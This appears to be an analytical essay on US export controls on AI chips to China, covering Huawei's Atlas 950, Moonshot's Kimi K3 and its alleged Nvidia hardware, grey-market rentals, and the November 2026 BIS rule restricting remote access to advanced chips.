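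The Atlas 950 is the size of a large hall and has 128 racks of processors. On paper, it matches roughly 4,100 H100s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks filled with B300s. When Xu announced the system in September 2025, he said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming NVL144 system, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost. Xu was comparing the whole Atlas 950 with a single Nvidia rack.

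Nobody outside Huawei can yet say how well the system works in practice. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this for 8,192 chips, so it groups them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods in the system. Data moves fast between neighbouring chips, but to cross the system it must pass through shared links that may become congested.

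A program can use the system well if most of its data moves only between nearby chips. Very large models made of many separate parts may suit it, because operators can spread the parts over thousands of chips. Other programs will leave many of the chips idle until data arrives. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show which programs run well. It also did not plan to ship the system until the last quarter of 2026, so what visitors saw in July was more an announced product than a working alternative to Nvidia.

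### Domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market

Chinese companies have done much better at taking over their home market than at matching Nvidia. Huang said Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent in 2025, and predicted about 8 per cent for Nvidia and 50 per cent for Huawei in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported a similar forecast for Chinese suppliers as a whole. Deng (2026) named Huawei and Cambricon as the main winners in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Xu says Huawei outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though he relied on Huawei's own data.

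Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia may be too low, since the company later reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in a single quarter. Market share is also a poor measure of whether buyers have enough chips. If Nvidia leaves and Huawei sells as many chips as before, Huawei's share rises even though Chinese developers get less computing power. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told AP that demand still exceeds supply.

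Beijing also contributed to this shift. By 2026 Washington was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing was discouraging purchases. The *Financial Times* reported that Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips only in operations abroad, while the American licences required buyers to use the chips inside China. Tom's Hardware said the two demands had left H200 shipments stuck at customs. American policy largely explains the lost sales from 2022 to 2025, but China's choices were partly responsible for those in 2026.

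### Kimi K3 and the chips behind it

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked like the strongest sign that China could do without American help. Its 2.8 trillion parameters are divided among 896 "experts", or specialised parts of the model. The model uses only 16 of them for each piece of text, which saves a great deal of computing. Moonshot says design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2.

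In blind tests on the comparison site Arena, developers ranked Moonshot's K3 first for building the visible parts of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on overall performance, according to Tom's Hardware.

Moonshot probably trained K3 on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that the company had used a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of its main investors. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. The Next Web reported that Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and declined to say which chips were involved. The cluster's location is also unclear. Moonshot's technical blog mentions tests on an H200 and on a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor", but these measured the speed of particular programs and do not show which chips trained the model.

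If the chips were H200s, Moonshot probably did not get access to them through licensed sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive said in June 2026 that the company had yet to earn any revenue from such sales, and K3 came out in July. Moonshot more likely used data centres abroad or the grey market. Renting chips abroad was generally legal at the time.

Michael Kratsios of the White House made a more serious accusation on 22 July. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Kratsios offered no public evidence. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it rented or bought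 them. Because Kratsios wrote "likely", his statement does not establish that K3 was trained on them.

K3 is therefore an achievement of Chinese engineers, but poor evidence that China is self-reliant in hardware. DeepSeek's experience was similar. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

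Chinese hardware has since advanced. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips. A group including Huawei then said it had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter version on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less computing than the first stage, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. The result shows that Chinese chips can do part of the training, though not yet the most demanding part.

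### Smuggling and the grey market

The grey market shows that Chinese companies can get around the controls but are still hampered by them. In November 2026 Bloomberg described financing documents for a deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. The servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

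Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reported that Moonshot disputes the documents and denies doing any business with the owner. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro also said they had no dealings with the firms involved. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an American licence, so the documents alone do not prove smuggling.

The price is better evidence of the controls' effect than the number of servers. Rent was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly four and a half times the American rate. If Nvidia chips could enter China freely, competition would bring the price close to the American one. The premium suggests that the controls make computing scarce and expensive even where they fail to keep the chips out.

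The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. If 200,000 of them were B300s, each with about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, they would match about 680,000 H100s, more than three quarters of what Huawei will produce in 2026. This overstates the amount, because many of the smuggled chips are probably older and weaker. But smuggling that is small relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales can still be large relative to China's own output.

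Huawei also benefits from smuggling, which supplies foreign memory for its chips. But Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply it, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, although the companies behind them have far less hardware. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for each major open-weight model by counting the days between its release and that of the first publicly available proprietary model to match or beat its score on the same index.

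| Open-weight model | Country | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary models with 368. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Both measures contradict claims in Chinese state media that the gap has "largely disappeared", though they put it at only about three to four months. They compare only publicly available models, so the actual gap between the laboratories may be longer.

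A gap of three months does not by itself show that the controls have failed, partly because foreign chips probably helped to train K3. If the model depended on Nvidia processors, that would be evidence both that buyers found a way round the controls and that Chinese chips could not fully replace American ones. Distillation may also account for some of K3's results.

The amount of computing power also matters. If the 20,000 chips reported for K3 were H200s, their combined computing power would equal only about 2 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. No realistic control could stop a large country from assembling that many. A shortage does more harm by limiting how many experiments a laboratory can try and how many users it can serve, which an index of the best models does not measure. Zheng wrote that Chinese companies lack the advanced hardware to expand their services quickly enough to meet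 demand.

Answering the question also requires comparing China with how it would have developed if it had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022, which nobody can do directly. Its models might be level with American ones, or its engineers might have had less reason to find efficiencies such as those in K3. The short gap between Chinese and American models rules out the strongest hope for the controls, that they would leave Chinese laboratories years behind, but it does not show that the controls had no effect.

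### Triolo, Khawaja and the cost to American companies

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Zheng that the US attempt to slow China's advanced AI had failed at many levels and done massive collateral damage to US companies. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research considered it a partial success. She said the controls had hurt China's ability to make chips cheaply and in large numbers, but a significant quantity of foreign AI chips still arrived through the grey market, and Chinese firms rented others through overseas cloud services.

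Triolo and Khawaja disagree less than they appear to, because Triolo was talking mainly about AI models and Khawaja about chips and factories. The evidence supports Khawaja on manufacturing, where SMIC's older machines and the shortage of memory hold Huawei back. On models, it supports Triolo if the controls were meant to keep China far from the frontier, but Triolo's verdict is too harsh if they were meant to make Chinese progress slower and more expensive. The rents in Qingyang are a fair indication of the expense. Access to chips overseas has also become less secure. In November 2026 Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after Washington announced new limits on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

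The evidence supports Triolo's point about the harm to American suppliers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as Washington intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. They lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The loss in market value reflects investors' expectations of future earnings, not the value of cancelled orders.

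Nvidia told investors in 2025 that its revenue forecast for one quarter would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions, Fortune reported. Triolo was particularly concerned that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research. This is a danger for a smaller supplier with a few large Chinese customers, but hardly for Nvidia. Its annual revenue reached almost $216 billion, and it expected $91 billion in the quarter from May to July 2026, excluding any data-centre computing sales to China.

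Researchers at CSIS have debated whether such losses matter for security. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* sets out the costs, including the failure to find new buyers. A contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that the controls reduce profits but argues that America's position relative to its competitors matters more than lost sales. On this view, the main danger is that foreign companies will fill the orders American companies have to refuse, which would help China catch up while the United States loses its market.

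That danger is serious for chipmaking tools, where Dutch and Japanese companies compete with American ones. In AI chips, Huawei took Nvidia's place in China, rather than a company from an allied country. For now, the controls on chipmaking tools and memory keep Huawei from making enough chips to supply its own customers, let alone compete with Nvidia abroad.

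## Both arguments applied to the November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American AI chips in third countries. Earlier controls dealt mainly with chips that Chinese companies bought, while this rule covers remote access, in which a customer uses a chip's computing power over the internet and the chip stays in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

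### What the rule requires

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, more than 20 in all, and those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It applies wherever the data centre is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the restriction as applying to data centres inside the embargoed countries, which would have been a far smaller change.

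The licence requirement attaches to the chip, not to the rental contract. An owner who later starts renting chips to a Chinese customer also needs a licence, even if that owner had no part in the original sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For example, a Malaysian company that bought chips for local customers would need a licence to start renting them to a Chinese one a year later. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

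BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, because it considers them less of a threat. Alibaba could presumably rent chips in Singapore to recommend goods to shoppers, but the data centre would need a licence before Alibaba could train its Qwen models there on the same scale. Beijing accuses Washington of ignoring this difference between ordinary and dangerous uses. The exception will be hard to police, though, because the same chips can do both jobs and BIS will depend on the data centre to know what its customer is running.

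A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the customer has no connection with China. BIS cited the "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to persuade a foreign factory that their advanced chips are not AI chips.

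The rule formally repealed the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which would have capped chip sales to more than 120 countries (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). It also repealed the control on model weights. BIS removed some restrictions as it added others, although it had never enforced the ones it removed.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS set the threshold at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. To find out whether a data centre exceeds it, the operator adds up the TPP of the chips that serve the restricted customers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of them.

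| Chip | TPP | Number of chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | about 577 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | about 222 |

A Chinese company using B300s reaches the limit at about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The 32 servers that Moonshot allegedly rented in Qingyang would hold 256 B300s at the usual eight per server. If they had been in Malaysia, they would have slightly exceeded the limit.

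A rough calculation shows how large a training run this allows. At 16 bits, 758 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. The cluster could therefore train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens.

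That model would be capable but not near the frontier. The cluster reported for Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 20,000 chips. If they were H200s, their total TPP was about 317 million, 26 times the threshold. A training run that took that cluster one month would take 758 chips more than two years. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, and the threshold is low enough to prevent that at any one site.

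The rule is less suited to stopping smaller military projects. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s to run Chinese models would need about 2 per cent of the permitted amount. TPP also measures speed rather than total work, so a customer that stays below the limit can run the chips indefinitely.

A company might try to get round the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. BIS anticipated this by counting together "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a single system. Training one model across several sites would almost certainly link them. But a company that needs chips to run separate experiments or answer users' questions could spread this work over unconnected data centres much more easily. Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power, which suggests the industry expects arguments about it.

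### The gap and the Megaspeed affair

Since October 2023 a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a licence to buy advanced chips. But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them to the Chinese company, American export controls generally did not apply to the rental. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS did not regard remote use as an export if the user could not download the software or obtain controlled technology.

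This position made sense when companies mostly rented computers to run websites and office software. It became harder to defend once a customer could rent enough chips to train a leading AI model. The new rule leaves the old advice formally in place but greatly narrows its effect. In the rule, BIS called the control a "logical extension" of existing ones.

The Singapore company Megaspeed, for example, used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, to provide computing power to Chinese companies. American investigators also suspect it of sending chips on to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson cites reports that its former head, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

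The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through its territory to Malaysia.

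American debate often conflates the two kinds of conduct at issue in the Megaspeed affair, diverting chips and renting them out. Diverting restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal, so the suspicion that Megaspeed did so is an argument for better enforcement. Renting out chips in Malaysia was generally legal, and only that part of Megaspeed's business shows the gap in the law. The new licence requirement for the five countries is relevant to diversion because it lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave.

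Megaspeed probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described the rule as a plan that officials might share with industry as soon as September. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

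In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the remote access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This was a public embarrassment for an agency that normally writes its own rules.

### Renting a chip and owning one

Washington's case is mostly persuasive. A company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished weights to its own computers in China. The chips stay in Malaysia, but the company gets the same model as if it owned them. If it is reasonable to refuse the company a licence to buy 20,000 chips, letting it use 20,000 over the internet defeats the purpose.

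BIS listed the dangers as better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". These are recognisable security concerns, and renting a chip makes none of them less serious. The rule also contains less of the language about American leadership that weakened the January 2026 licensing policy. (BIS writes "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an order by Trump, but the change of name does not affect what the rule covers.)

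A data centre operator can check who a customer is, record how much computing it uses and cut it off. Washington has much less control over a chip once it is in China. Supervised rental could therefore be safer than sale, which is one reason to favour a softer rule on remote access. A government worried about military use might prefer to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad under strict conditions. Case-by-case licences could allow this, depending on how often BIS grants them.

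In the six months to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese companies, yet it now requires a licence if one of them wants remote access to more than 758 H100s in Malaysia. Critics could reasonably ask how remote access can endanger the United States if selling chips to Chinese companies does not.

American officials have a fairly good answer. The approved sales also needed licences, and the January policy covered only chips with a TPP below 21,000. Chinese developers renting abroad could use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, so remote access gave them better hardware than Washington would let them buy. This explains why BIS wanted to control rentals of Blackwells, but not why it set the same threshold for H200s.

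The rule also leaves a large gap within the United States. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. No chips leave the country, so there is no export to license. American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Thailand, but a Chinese company could still copy a model trained in Texas.

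### Chinese companies and third countries

MOFCOM responded on 17 November, the day after BIS issued the rule. A spokesperson said the United States had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). "Generalized" is a literal translation of Xi's *fanhua*. The spokesperson added that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way".

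The complaint about third countries is the more substantial part of this statement. Under the new rule, a Malaysian company with a data centre in Malaysia needs Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer, even if their contract is legal in both countries, because American technology went into the chips. The requirement still applies if a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own product, however small the American share.

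China claimed a similar power in its suspended rare-earth rules of October 2025, which set a minimum of 0.1 per cent of a product's value. The American approach is stricter on paper, but an AI chip is the main component of the server that contains it, whereas the Chinese rule could have covered a motor because of a few cents' worth of magnet. Neither government is in a good position to object when the other claims jurisdiction beyond its own border.

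BIS threatened governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its export control system. Import restrictions would punish a country's exporters of goods such as clothing or furniture for what happened in a data centre. This threat fits Xi's second charge in Shanghai, that some countries place their own security above that of others, better than his charge of overstretching. The danger BIS cites is real enough, but other countries would bear much of the burden of guarding against it.

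The choice of the five countries does not look like punishment for siding with Beijing. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil signed up to WAICO, but Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. Trade figures also provide some evidence of diversion. According to Nanos and colleagues, China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so the difference consists largely of servers that travelled through other countries.

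Many of those could be ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. But the ones coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far more than most other servers cost. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The total is uncertain because customs records do not identify the chips and SemiAnalysis sells data on the subject. The prices still make large-scale diversion through those two countries likely, but they don't explain why BIS added Brazil.

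Gayed sees the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States as a commercial advantage. An American cloud company can send chips to its data centre in Thailand without the new country licence, while a Thai competitor must apply for one and wait. Gayed was writing for investors and recommending Nvidia's shares, but the description is accurate. BIS can reply that American companies are easier to inspect and prosecute. The exemption also does not restore unlicensed remote access above the threshold, because American companies, like all others, need a licence before renting that much computing power to Chinese customers.

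Under world trade law, the exemption could be harder to defend than the restriction on Chinese customers. Thailand could bring a most-favoured-nation claim, since most other countries get easier terms for the same chips. The United States would have to invoke the security exception against a country it has no conflict with, and argue that the emergency lies in its relations with China. A panel might accept that, since requiring licences for a transit country plausibly helps prevent diversion. It would be more sceptical if Thai companies with no Chinese customers had to wait months for licences.

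Beijing weakens its position by using the same phrase for very different measures. In October, according to a Global Times headline, the foreign ministry accused the United States of overstretching national security by banning government agencies from using DeepSeek. A government's choice of its own software has little effect on other countries' trade, but the remote-access rule affects contracts between companies in two other countries, so Beijing should have made a more specific complaint about it.

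### Halted shipments and Moonshot

Companies began cutting back before BIS had refused any licences. Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean news report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

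AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same firm's research, reports that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. The figure combines delays and cancellations, and a project waiting for a licence may still go ahead. Still, it suggests that the rule's immediate effects went beyond its text. A complete halt to shipments affects hospitals and banks in Malaysia as well as Chinese AI laboratories, though the halt may end once sellers learn how quickly BIS grants licences.

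Under the rule, Chinese developers now need American permission to use large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad, a practice their own government had reportedly encouraged. They also face Chinese pressure not to buy the chips for use at home.

Moonshot had already dropped its $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company believes the gap between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all overseas access to Nvidia chips. Licences, smaller rentals or smuggled chips could soften this worst case. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and serve users from data centres abroad.

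If Moonshot's estimate is roughly right, rented American chips accounted for much of the company's speed, which supports the factual part of Washington's case. Beijing can cite the same estimate as evidence that the controls hold back a commercial company with no published military role. The two governments disagree more about whether slowing Moonshot is a legitimate aim than about how the rule will affect the company.

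### From the Shenzhen meeting to early December

Trump left for Asia on the day BIS issued the rule. He and Xi had met in Beijing in May and again in September, and they met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, as the rule took effect. The meeting was warm and included talk of guardrails for AI, but they did not settle the dispute over chips.

Five days later, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on mineral sales to American civilian buyers. It had threatened countermeasures only a week before, and letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy one. By extending it for just two months, Beijing preserved the truce but could still threaten to restore the ban soon. Several American and Chinese deadlines now fall close together.

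| Date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way when the American rule took effect must be complete |
| 10 January 2027 | China's suspension of its wider rare-earth rules ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the American rule close |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of the civilian ban on gallium, germanium and antimony ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving large Chinese customers need a licence |

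The comment period comes after the rule because BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect first and can be changed later. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. BIS had been preparing the rule for months, so it would have had time to consult the five countries and the data centre industry first, although early notice would also have given Chinese companies time to rent or move chips.

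Nanos and colleagues reported that Jensen Huang was back in charge of Nvidia by 4 December, but they expected no return to the old policy and named two bills that could tighten export controls further. One, Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, would write control over remote access into law, whereas BIS created the November rule by itself and could withdraw it, as it withdrew the diffusion framework. The other, MATCH, concerns allies' exports of chipmaking equipment.

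In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Lawmakers were apparently waiting for Trump's approval, judging by the Washington Sun's headline on 3 December, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.
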